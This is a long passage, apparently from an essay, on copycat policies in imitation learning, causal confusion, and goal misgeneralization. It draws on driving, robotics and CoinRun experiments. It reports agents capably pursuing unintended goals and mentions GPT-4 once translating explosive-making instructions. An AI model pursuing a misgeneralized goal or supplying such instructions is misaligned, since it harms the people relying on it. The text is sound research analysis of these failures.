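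An example with invented numbers shows how this separates the protector from the matcher. Suppose the protector loses 5 points for the delay when it brakes and 1,000 if it hits someone. With a pedestrian ahead, braking scores −5 and driving on scores −1,000. If the pedestrian were guaranteed to stay unhurt, driving on would score 0, which beats −5, so the protector braked in order to keep the pedestrian unhurt. If the brake lamp were guaranteed to light up instead, driving on would still score −1,000, so lighting the lamp was not part of its aim.

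The matcher scores 1 if it does what the demonstrator would do and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator would brake, so braking scores 1 and driving on scores 0. If the pedestrian's safety were guaranteed and the demonstrator's choice stayed the same, driving on would still score 0, so the matcher did not brake in order to keep anyone safe. If the match were guaranteed instead, driving on would score as well as braking, so the matcher braked in order to match. This fits a general result from Ward and colleagues, who prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. The pedestrian's safety is not on such a path for the matcher. A matcher that could influence the demonstrator would also have a reason to talk that person into more predictable habits, which would not serve the protector's goal.

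Nobody can look up a trained policy's utility function, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioral version of the test, in which the experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent's behavior changes. They prove that this version agrees with the original definition if the agent picks the best policy under every intervention and changes its behavior only when that strictly increases its utility. Driving policies fall well short of these conditions, but the test is still informative. If the experimenter puts the pedestrian behind a sturdy barrier, the protector drives on but the shape driver still stops, so the shape driver was not stopping to keep the pedestrian safe.

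Putting the pedestrian behind a barrier changes both the pedestrian's safety and what the demonstrator would do. The demonstrator would drive past, so the matcher would too, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the matcher wanted the pedestrian to be safe. A better experiment would use a pane of toughened glass that the imitators can detect but the demonstrator would overlook. The demonstrator would then brake, and so would the matcher, while the protector would drive on.

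Ward and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioral test, the model had intended to get the user to seek help, which seems right. In another exchange, it translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Read naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have told the model what the text was about, or changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. Under either explanation, the sentence did more than tell the model that the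 user already had this knowledge.

### Copying movements and copying aims

Psychologists have tried to draw the same distinctions in small children. The review *What's Special about Human Imitation?* distinguishes between copying a demonstrator's movements, copying the visible result, and copying something unseen, such as the intention behind the act. In the best-known experiment, from 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király had 14-month-old infants watch an adult turn on a lamp by pressing it with the forehead. Some infants saw an adult whose hands were free, while others saw an adult who pretended to be cold and clutched a blanket with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen the adult with free hands used their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen the adult holding the blanket.

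The proposed explanation is that the infants considered the adult's situation. An adult with free hands must have some reason to use the forehead, but an adult holding a blanket has no choice, so an infant with free hands has no need to do the same. If this is right, most of the infants in the blanket group shared the adult's aim and therefore did not copy the movement, which would count as failure if they were scored like a cloned policy, on how well their actions matched the adult's.

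The rational explanation may not be right. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, first reproduced the contrast: 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 when they were not. They then had the adult wear the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up game to get the infants used to it. The adult's hands were just as busy, but 11 of 15 infants now copied the head touch. Beisert and colleagues conclude that the unfamiliar blanket had distracted the infants from the action, and that their result rules out the rational explanation. That is a strong conclusion to draw from groups of 15. An infant who has just played ball for five minutes with someone who never uses their hands might also think that not using hands is part of the game.

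Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children in two studies and found no significant difference between visible and covered hands. Their adult gave no sign of being cold, which may have made the reason for the blanket harder to grasp, and one of the two groups in the first study had only ten children. Still, the original finding now looks fragile. The design also has the same problem as the barrier on the road. The blanket changed both the adult's reason for using the forehead and what the infants saw, so we cannot tell which of the two they responded to.

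### If goals are patterns in behavior

Some philosophers doubt that a demonstrator's goal is a definite fact that a good enough test would find, as assumed so far. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, whether someone has a belief is like whether they have a virus, an objective matter of what is inside them. For an interpretationist, it is more like whether they have style or talent, where the answer depends partly on what one is interested in. Dennett still thinks some answers are better than others. In *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, but who would miss objective patterns if they never saw people as having beliefs and aims. In *Real Patterns*, he compares beliefs to centers of gravity, which he counts as real because they are good abstract objects.

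This view suits the question well because it doesn't rely on hidden facts about what a policy "really" wants, and it applies to people and machines alike. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that interpretationists and holders of closely related views, who identify beliefs and desires with dispositions to act, look at everything a system is disposed to do. Whether an imitator shares the demonstrator's goal then depends on whether attributing that goal to it, such as wanting nobody hurt, predicts what it does across the situations it could meet. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a definition of this type, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that it behaves as one would expect if it were optimizing for that goal.

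Interpretationism doesn't make it any safer to infer a goal from a match on recordings, because recordings sample only a small part of what an imitator is disposed to do. The description "It wants nobody hurt" predicts the lamp driver's behavior well on the recordings and badly almost everywhere else. A realist would treat its failures on the road as evidence that it lacks the goal, while an interpretationist would treat them as part of what it means to lack the goal.

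On this view, we can't expect a single correct answer about which goals a system has. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) starts from outward behavior alone and holds that there are in general many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs toward cheese wants this cheese or any cheese, now or later, or just wants to stop being hungry, and they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Similarly, the protector may want nobody hurt, no collisions, or no blame, and on many streets it would behave the same way under each goal. An observer can still rule out a goal without being able to name the right one. The lamp driver isn't looking after pedestrians, whether one describes it as wanting to brake when the lamp is on or as wanting nothing.

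The views disagree mainly about the matcher. When the demonstrator is an ordinary human who sometimes misses a pedestrian in fog, the matcher behaves differently from the protector, so an interpretationist can tell them apart. If the demonstrator never made a mistake and never changed, the two might act alike in every possible situation, and an interpretationist would then see no remaining difference between their goals. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines internal representations as well as dispositions to act. If having a goal requires the right representations, the two drivers could still differ, because the protector could represent the pedestrian's safety as the thing to secure while the matcher represents the demonstrator's next move. An experimenter would have to examine those representations to find out.

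## The argument from copycat policies, premise by premise

Engineers seldom search an imitator's network for a representation of the pedestrian's safety. They usually have only a score on held-out recordings, and copycat policies support a four-premise argument that such a score can establish little.

1. Training rewards agreement with the demonstrator in the recorded situations and nothing else.
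2. Several rules agree with the demonstrator in those situations, and some of them ignore what moved the demonstrator to act.
3. The training loss is not always lowest for the demonstrator's own rule, and another rule may be easier to learn.
4. In use, the imitator meets situations that the recordings lack.

The conclusion is that a close match in behavior does not show that the imitator's choices have the same causes as the demonstrator's, let alone that the two share a goal.

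If a score measures only fit to the recordings, and several rules fit them, the score cannot distinguish between those rules. These two premises are enough for the conclusion. The claim about the loss is meant to answer the objection that training tends to find the right rule anyway. The claim about new situations explains why the difference matters in practice, since an imitator's choice of rule would not affect anyone's safety if it met only situations from the recordings.

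The argument has a gap at the words "still less". The driver with a heat sensor responds to different features from the demonstrator but wants the same thing, so a difference in causes does not prove a difference in goals. The conclusion still holds because it is about evidence, and a score that cannot distinguish two causes of braking cannot distinguish two goals behind it either.

### Agreement on the recordings

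The first premise nearly follows from the cloning loss, which measures only how closely the policy matches the demonstrator's actions. But the premise covers only what training rewards. The network's design and the scale of its inputs also influence which rule it learns.

Park and Levine measured how much the scale of the inputs can matter. They trained policies for a simulated robot arm on an endless stream of fresh demonstrations, using four versions of the inputs that contained the same information and differed only in scale, for example with the position coordinates multiplied by 10 or by 0.1. The training and validation losses were almost the same across versions, but the policies' success at the tasks differed substantially. Park and Levine think the policies generalize differently to unfamiliar situations. To support this, they compared the policies' actions with the demonstrator's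 in situations that the policies themselves had reached. The error in those situations tracked success better than the usual validation error did.

That experiment shows that different policies can have the same score, but not that any of them ignored what guided the demonstrator. The drone in *Aero-VPA* is better evidence of that. Its cloned policy chose the same type of maneuver as the demonstrator in 98% of 5,000 held-out frames, yet completed none of its 60 missions. *Aero-VPA* then replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. A different last command changed the policy's output by 0.85 meters per second. A different camera image or a different goal changed it by only 0.01, so on the demonstrator's frames the output barely depended on where the policy had been told to go.

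### Two policies at the traffic light

The copycat makes fewer errors on the recording than the policy that misreads the light in 3 frames out of 100. The cloning loss favors it too, and by a wide margin. Statisticians compare such rules by log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a rule gives to the recorded actions. The cloning loss is the average of the same logarithms with the sign reversed, so a higher log-likelihood means a lower loss. Suppose the copycat gives a probability of 0.99 to repeating the previous action. Over 100 predictions with one switch, its log-likelihood is

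$$99 \ln 0.99 + \ln 0.01 \approx -5.6$$

The rival gives 0.97 to the action that fits the color it perceives, and scores

$$97 \ln 0.97 + 3 \ln 0.03 \approx -13.5$$

The recording is therefore about 2,600 times as probable under the copycat policy as under the policy that reads the light. Ten recordings like it would raise the ratio to about $10^{34}$. If the imitator perceived the light perfectly, the light-reading policy could give every recorded action a probability close to 1, and the recording would be about 270 times as probable under that policy as under the copycat. The recording is equally probable under both policies when the imitator misperceives the light as often as the driver changes pedals, which here is once in 100 frames.

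A policy could also use both cues, and it would fit better than either rival. Say the light changes once in 100 frames. When the perceived color calls for a change of pedal, the probability that the driver really does change is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.97}{0.01 \times 0.97 + 0.99 \times 0.03} \approx 0.25$$

because misreadings are about three times as common as real changes. This policy's log-likelihood is about −2.3, if the misreadings fall on frames other than the switch. But its most likely action is always to repeat the last one. If it always takes the most likely action, the car stays at the green light just as the copycat's does. If it samples from its probabilities instead, it moves off after about four frames of green, and it also drives off at a red light about once in 130 frames. The best fit for an imitator with this eyesight responds to the demonstrator's reason, but too weakly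 to drive well.

### When the real cause is easy to see

With perfect perception, the demonstrator's rule fits the data as well as any rule can, but training may still not arrive at it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this with artificial data in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each of their 1,000 training examples had an answer of +1 or −1, a true feature that always equaled the answer, a shortcut feature that equaled it about 90% of the time, and 298 random noise features. They multiplied the shortcut by 10 to make it the larger signal.

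Puli and colleagues trained a simple linear model that classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about one billionth. They then tested it on data in which the shortcut equaled the answer only 10% of the time. Its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, although the true feature still gave the right answer every time.

Among solutions that fit every example, this kind of training tends toward the one that separates the examples with the smallest weights. The shortcut is ten times as large as the true feature, so a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the true feature. The shortcut fails for one example in ten, and the model gets those right by memorizing their noise. At the traffic light, the equivalent would be a policy that copies its previous action except at the 61st frame, which it recognizes by a cloud over the junction.

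This was a classification exercise with a linear model, on data built to favor the shortcut, and no policy acted on its own predictions. Puli and colleagues also designed training losses that push a model to be equally confident on all examples, which reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks. So the premise may be right that ease of learning favors another rule, but whether it does depends on the training method.

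### The objection that nothing was confounded

Spencer and colleagues accept that copycats occur and deny that causality has much to do with them. De Haan and colleagues had described the previous situation and action as a confounder, a common cause of what the imitator now observes and what the demonstrator now does. A confounder misleads when it is missing from the data. If $s$ is the present situation and $a$ the action, the relation between them is free of confounding when

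$$P(a \mid do(s)) = P(a \mid s)$$

In the experiments at issue, the previous situation and action were in the recordings, so Spencer and colleagues found no true confounder.

The result that cloning would find the demonstrator's rule depends on unlimited recordings, a model able to express the rule, and full support, meaning that every combination of circumstances turns up in the recordings at least occasionally. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise holds that cloning can match the demonstrator's performance when nothing relevant is hidden and the imitator's inputs are rich enough.

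Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes. In their bounds, $T$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is the imitator's error rate in situations the demonstrator visits. $C$ is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the imitator visits a situation to how often the demonstrator does. $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss.

| Regime | Can the imitator express the demonstrator's rule? | Does the demonstrator enter every situation the imitator will reach? | Limit on the extra cost of cloning |
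|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | None, once $\epsilon$ reaches 0 |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | $TCu\epsilon$, and at most $T^2\epsilon$ |
| Hard | No | No | $T^2\epsilon$ |

In the easy regime, more data and a larger model solve the problem. An imitator that never errs stays in situations the demonstrator would have met, unless something outside it changes. In the hard regime, the imitator can reach situations where no recording shows how to recover, and someone has to ask the demonstrator what to do. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many practical problems fall between the two regimes.

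The traffic light fits the middle regime if the imitator misreads the light. The light is green with the foot still on the brake in 1 of every 100 frames of the recording and 40 of every 100 frames of the copycat's own drive, so $C$ is 40. If each wrong action counts as 1 error, the limit is $100 \times 40 \times 1 \times 0.01 = 40$ errors, which is the number the copycat makes. Spencer and colleagues propose running the imitator in a simulator, counting how often it reaches each situation, and weighting the recorded frames accordingly. The one frame where the driver changes pedals would then count 40 times, and the copycat's weighted error would rise from 1% to 40%.

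The objection shows that cloning doesn't always produce copycats, but the argument depends only on the claim that it can produce them while the score looks excellent. The light reader with poor eyesight fails one of the stated conditions because it cannot express the driver's rule, and the other conditions often fail too.

### Situations the demonstrator never enters

Full support is hard to achieve, especially when the demonstrator is skilled. A careful driver does not sit at a green light for 40 frames, so the recordings don't show how to recover from doing so. The dashboard brake lamp is a harder case because it is wired to light only when somebody brakes. More hours of ordinary driving would never show it lit without braking; someone would have to switch it on by hand. When a situation has zero probability in the recordings, $P(a \mid s)$ is undefined, and a policy can do anything in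 that situation and still count as a perfect clone.

Park and Levine use an endless stream of demonstrations, so there is no shortage of data, but the demonstrations keep to narrow paths, as human ones do. Policies that also received a history of past situations fitted these demonstrations better but could perform worse. Park and Levine leave open whether these policies copied their previous actions or just had more inputs that could take unfamiliar values. Spencer and colleagues could accept either explanation, because unlimited data from a narrow demonstrator still lacks full support.

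Guo and colleagues formalize their explanation of why the correction module fails, and conclude that no amount of data removes its shortcut. The proof is sound, but it does not refute Spencer and colleagues, because a module that cloned the operator perfectly would still produce the operator's action. The problem with the shortcut is that it leaves the robot model's existing skill unused.

### What the demonstrator knew

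Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning can fail even with infinite data if the demonstrator acts on something the imitator cannot observe.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example from highways filmed by drones. The drone records positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver watches. In their simplified version, the traffic situation $Z$ and the tail light $L$ are each independently equally likely to be 0 or 1. The driver accelerates when $Z$ and $L$ are equal and otherwise holds back, which is always the right choice and earns a reward of 1. In the drone's recordings, the driver accelerates half the time whether $Z$ is 0 or 1. A clone that reproduces these frequencies exactly accelerates at random and earns 0.5 on average.

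Hidden information does not always do this damage. Zhang and colleagues prove that the clone would perform as well as the driver if the tail light affected the driver's actions but did not directly affect how well they turned out. The clone would do so even though it could not see one of the driver's reasons for acting. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the analysis to tasks with several decisions in a row.

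Hidden information can also produce a copycat in another way over a series of decisions. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of human drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. An imitator without the forecast can learn from recordings of these drivers that fast driving goes with dry roads, which is true of drivers who know the forecast. When the imitator drives, it can take its own speed as a sign that there is no ice.

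Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, put numbers on this error, using a game with five levers. One lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The imitator sees only the past pulls and payouts. While it is predicting the demonstrator, each pull is good evidence about which lever is best. Then it plays alone, and its first pull is random. Suppose that pull pays nothing. If the imitator treats the pull as the demonstrator's, the probability that it has found the best lever is

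$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Before the pull, the probability that this lever was the right one was 0.2, so the failure raised it. If the imitator ignores its own choice and counts only the payout, the probability correctly falls to about 0.08. In one of three sample runs, the imitator pulled the same wrong lever 19 times out of 20.

This imitator repeats itself even though it has learned the recordings perfectly. Better vision would not help, and Ortega and colleagues state that neither a more expressive model nor more data removes the bias. Vuorio and colleagues tested this by generating new demonstrations for every training update, so the clone never ran short of data. In the lever task, the clone learned almost exactly the policy that best predicts the demonstrator, but it played far worse than the demonstrator when its own actions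 were used. In three simulated control tasks, clones also did much worse than otherwise identical imitators that could see the hidden fact.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". By reasons they mean the hidden facts the demonstrator acted on, which can include its goal. In one of Vuorio and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot had to run to a destination. The demonstrator knew the destination exactly, but the imitator had only a noisy indicator of it. A clone in that position can start to treat its own direction of travel as evidence of where it is supposed to go.

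The problem shrinks when outcomes reveal the hidden fact. When a car starts to slide, its driver has good evidence of ice, whatever the car's speed suggested. Vuorio and colleagues also prove that the right policy can in principle be worked out from recordings alone, if each is infinitely long, the hidden fact stays fixed throughout it, and every combination of situation and action keeps recurring. But this requires a method that separates the evidence outcomes provide from the evidence actions provide, and neither plain cloning nor reweighting the frames does that. According to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), methods like reweighting change where training evaluates the loss, but keep the same observed relation between what the imitator sees and what the demonstrator does.

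### From the policy to the goal

Suppose all the conditions hold and cloning recovers the demonstrator's policy. The imitator then makes the same choices as the demonstrator throughout the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. Whether it also has the same goal depends on what it would do if the environment changed.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much an observed policy leaves open, even when the observer knows the goal. A medical system chooses between two treatments, and it aims to make a good outcome as likely as possible. It knows exactly how well each treatment works on its present patients. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the disease that agree on everything observable about these patients. They then suppose that all patients start taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure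 at a set level. Working through the definitions of the two models gives these chances of a good outcome:

| Situation | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The system now gives treatment 1 under either model. Once the patients take the second drug, it would stay with treatment 1 under the first model and switch to treatment 0 under the second. Nothing in its record shows which model it has. An observer who saw it switch could not tell whether it had a different goal or a different belief about blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues stress that behavior still provides some information, and in other cases it lets an observer rule out certain choices in advance.

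Agents with the same policy can also have different goals. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer a reward function from behavior, have long known that several reward functions can produce the same policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together reward functions that no learner could distinguish by observing a given kind of behavior. For example, two drivers might both want to get home, but the second also gains a point for every meter nearer to home and loses one for every meter farther away. Every route home earns the second driver the same bonus, so both choose the same routes. If a flood closes the last bridge, the first might turn back, while the second still has a reason to drive up to the water.

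The way a demonstrator discounts future rewards adds to the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies demonstrators who do not discount at the constant rate that learning systems usually assume. In nearly all environments, for any reward function such a demonstrator might have, another reward function produces the same observed policy but a different best policy for a learner that discounts at the constant rate. Observing the demonstrator in several tasks reduces the ambiguity, according to earlier work reviewed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

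A stricter definition of recovery would require the imitator to act as the demonstrator would under every intervention, including floods and new drugs. Cloning does not guarantee this. An imitator that met the standard might still be the matcher, which drives on in the fog because the demonstrator would have.

### What one case proves and what needs a rate

The car at the green light is a counterexample to the claim that a close match guarantees a shared goal. Its policy matched the driver's actions 99 times in 100, but it does nothing to get across the junction when the light changes. Under the looser definition, sharing a goal requires changing means when circumstances change, so this policy lacks the driver's goal. Imitators therefore need not acquire the demonstrator's goals, however rare such policies are.

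The claim that imitators usually fail to acquire the demonstrator's goal is different and needs its own evidence. Supporting it would require taking a fair sample of imitators that closely match their demonstrators and counting how many rely on the wrong cue. The copycat experiments don't provide such a sample, because researchers chose or modified the tasks to expose the problem.

Spencer and colleagues offer some contrary evidence. They trained clones on 25 demonstrations each in standard simulated tasks, with and without the previous action as an input, and measured the reward each clone earned when acting on its own.

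| Task | Demonstrator | Clone | Clone that also sees the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| Walker2D | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

Giving the clone the previous action as an extra input made a large difference only on Ant and Walker2D, where results varied so much that the drop in performance may be chance. On MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found causal confusion, the clone with the extra input did slightly better. Spencer and colleagues attribute the contrast to stronger optimization and different models. They conclude that the standard tasks are too easy, not that copycats are rare in practice, because in all of these tasks the imitator sees everything it needs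 and can express the demonstrator's rule.

A failure rate would also not show how often clones rely on the wrong cue. A clone that earns the demonstrator's reward in a simulator may do so for the demonstrator's reasons or for others that happen to work there, as with the clone that cannot see a harmless tail light. A close match to the recordings does not help to estimate how often this happens. If 30 of every 100 policies that a training method produces rely on the wrong cue, and all 100 fit the recordings equally well, then a policy that fits well still has a 30% chance of relying on the wrong cue. An engineer has to estimate that figure another way, for instance by swapping inputs one at a time, as the drone's designers did, across many policies that were not chosen for their failures.

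## How copycat policies relate to goal misgeneralization

When copycat policies fail, they usually stop doing anything useful, as when a car stays stopped at a green light or a robot falls over. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, a system stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Whether copycat policies are evidence of a risk of goal misgeneralization depends on how similar learning the wrong cue is to learning the wrong goal.

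### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Its agents were trained by reinforcement learning, so they earned points for results and had no demonstrator to match. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. The game generates its levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them.

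During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved it to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers trained new agents with the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels, the agents ignored the coin much less often.

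In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 levels. The agents scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they earned their points by bumping into it on the way. In the original experiment, the agents missed the coin slightly less often than they would have if they couldn't see it, so the coin may have attracted them a little.

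An agent that runs to the end of the level could be heading right or heading for the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it to the right all 114 times it got there. But the critic, which estimates how many points to expect and so guides the training of the part of the system that chooses moves, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. A visible coin made no clear difference to the critic's estimate, even though the designers had rewarded reaching the coin.

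### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training $R$, and the reward that the agent appears to pursue $R'$. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of $R$ in a new environment because it is capably pursuing a different $R'$. To separate this from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ and require, on average, that

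$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The left side is the probability of the path if something is pursuing a reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The right side is the probability of the path under a fixed rule with no aim, called a device, averaged over many such rules.

In a small grid, one policy walked to where the goal had been during training. Its path was about 8 million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the alternative. Another policy had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. Its calculated probability of being an agent was only 7%.

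The rule "keep braking" and a reward for standing still both perfectly predict the behavior of a car that stays at a green light. The car seems to belong with the second policy because the rule fits, but choosing between these explanations depends on which rewards and rules the analyst considers plausible beforehand. Shah and colleagues handle such cases by requiring that the task the system performs well be non-trivial.

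Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization also covers systems trained without rewards. A system misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but its behavior fits some other goal. It has a capability if a little extra training would bring it out. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal or desire anything, and Shah and colleagues credit Dennett's intentional stance as its inspiration. So a "goal" in these experiments is a pattern in behavior, as it is for an interpretationist.

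### An agent that followed the wrong partner

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents to demonstrate this kind of failure. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind also found a case that nobody had designed to produce a wrong goal. It involved an agent that Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, also at DeepMind, had trained to learn from others in real time (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022).

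The agent moves around a simulated landscape with obstacles and colored spheres. It has to discover the correct order for visiting the spheres, which repeats within an episode and changes between episodes. Visiting the correct next sphere earns a point, and visiting a wrong one loses a point. With five spheres there are 24 possible cycles, and two of them earn points (one is the reverse of the other), so a guess has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. In training, the agent often had a partner, a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent earned points only for its own visits to spheres, not for following the bot.

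Even so, the training made following the bot useful. An additional loss trained the agent's network to predict where the bot was, and agents trained without this loss did not solve even part of the task. The bot also vanished at random moments, so the agent had to remember the route. In a small, unchanging world with four spheres, the agent first learned to follow the bot, then to remember its route, and finally to find the correct order of the spheres by trial and error, after which the bot made little difference. Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted an agent that learns from others, so they made the worlds harder as the agent improved, and it never reached that last stage.

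The agent learned to imitate the bot very closely. In 1,000 trials, the bot demonstrated one of the two correct directions, and the agent went the same way in every cycle it completed.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it, losing points, and scored far worse than a policy that moves at random. The agent received its latest reward as an input, so it had the information to detect the mistake. Bhoopchand and colleagues saw the same behavior and found that the agent kept repeating a wrong route after the bot had left, so it was doing more than staying close to the bot. Shah and colleagues describe the agent's apparent goal as imitating the demonstration.

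This happened because the agent's training partners were all nearly perfect, so "go where the partner goes" and "collect points, using the partner as a guide" led to the same moves. The two rules conflict only when a partner walks into a penalty. The agent had almost never experienced that, so it had no occasion to learn that a penalty is a reason to stop trusting a partner. Bhoopchand and colleagues call the outcome unsurprising for this reason. They also found a neuron that became active while the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not the visit had earned a point. A single neuron is weak evidence, but this one fits the idea that the network tracked arriving at spheres separately from being rewarded.

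One might doubt that this is goal misgeneralization. The agent could not solve the task without a bot, so perhaps it followed the anti-expert because it had no other way to find the order. The capabilities that Shah and colleagues list are crossing the terrain and imitating another agent, not finding an order alone. It is an open question whether a little extra training would bring out that ability, and whether the case meets their definition depends on the answer. But a lack of ability does not explain why the agent kept following, since it could have stood still, which would usually have earned it 0 or 1 point instead of a large loss.

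The agent resembles the matcher, the imagined driver who wants only to do what the demonstrator would do. It did well with a good partner and badly with a bad one, as the matcher would. But its designers had trained it to earn points, and imitation was at first only a means of earning them. The expert bot visited spheres in the order that earned points, and the agent copied its route. If the agent also acquired the aim of earning points, it did not keep that aim when its partner changed.

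### What the two failures share and where they differ

Copycat policies and misgeneralized goals both arise because more than one rule fits the training data. Repeating the driver's previous action fits the same recordings as obeying the traffic light, just as going to the coin fits the same levels as going to the right-hand end. According to Shah and colleagues, which rule a network learns depends on its built-in tendencies and on chance. A change in the situation can reveal which rule it learned if the rules now call for different actions.

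An agent's own actions can put it in situations unlike those it was trained on. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always around. When it ran for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering useless shields at the expense of apples. Both this agent and the copycat get themselves into unfamiliar situations, the copycat by failing to move and this agent by successfully destroying the monsters.

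Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a result that closely parallels the copycat's error rate. Suppose that the score in each training level runs from 0 to 1, and that pursuing the wrong goal costs something in only a fraction $\alpha$ of levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, it can accept this one whenever

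$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

With the coin somewhere unusual in 1 level out of 100, the policy that ignores it falls short by at most 0.01. As with the copycat's single error in 100 frames, the situations that would expose the wrong rule are too rare to affect the score much. The theorem establishes only that such a policy is possible, not that training is likely to find it. (As a remedy, the same paper proposes training on the levels where a policy falls furthest short of the best one.)

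The CoinRun agent competently gets past every enemy on its way to the wrong place, whereas the stalled car pursues nothing, or at least nothing that takes any skill. Langosco and colleagues consider the competent failure more dangerous, because an incompetent system can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations. Improvements can also affect the two failures differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a world model and a learned reward. A better world model would make it more competent, but if the reward is wrong, the system would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

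The narrower a copycat's failure, the more it looks like the result of a wrong goal, so some copycats are harder to classify than the stalled car. Waymo's engineers warned about a driving network that would stop at a sign only if it was already slowing down. If that network keeps to its lane and avoids other cars but runs every stop sign, one could say either that it competently pursues a goal that doesn't include obeying stop signs or that it simply lacks the skill of stopping at them.

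### From a wrong cue to a wrong goal

One could argue from copycat policies to misgeneralized goals. An imitator can match its demonstrator while relying on the wrong cue, because the training data fit several cues. If the imitator also acquires a goal, the data again fit several, so training might produce a wrong goal as easily as a wrong cue. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) make this connection in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. They write that earlier work studied causal confusion as a cause of complete failure, but that it can also make agents pursue incorrect goals, and they give CoinRun as the example.

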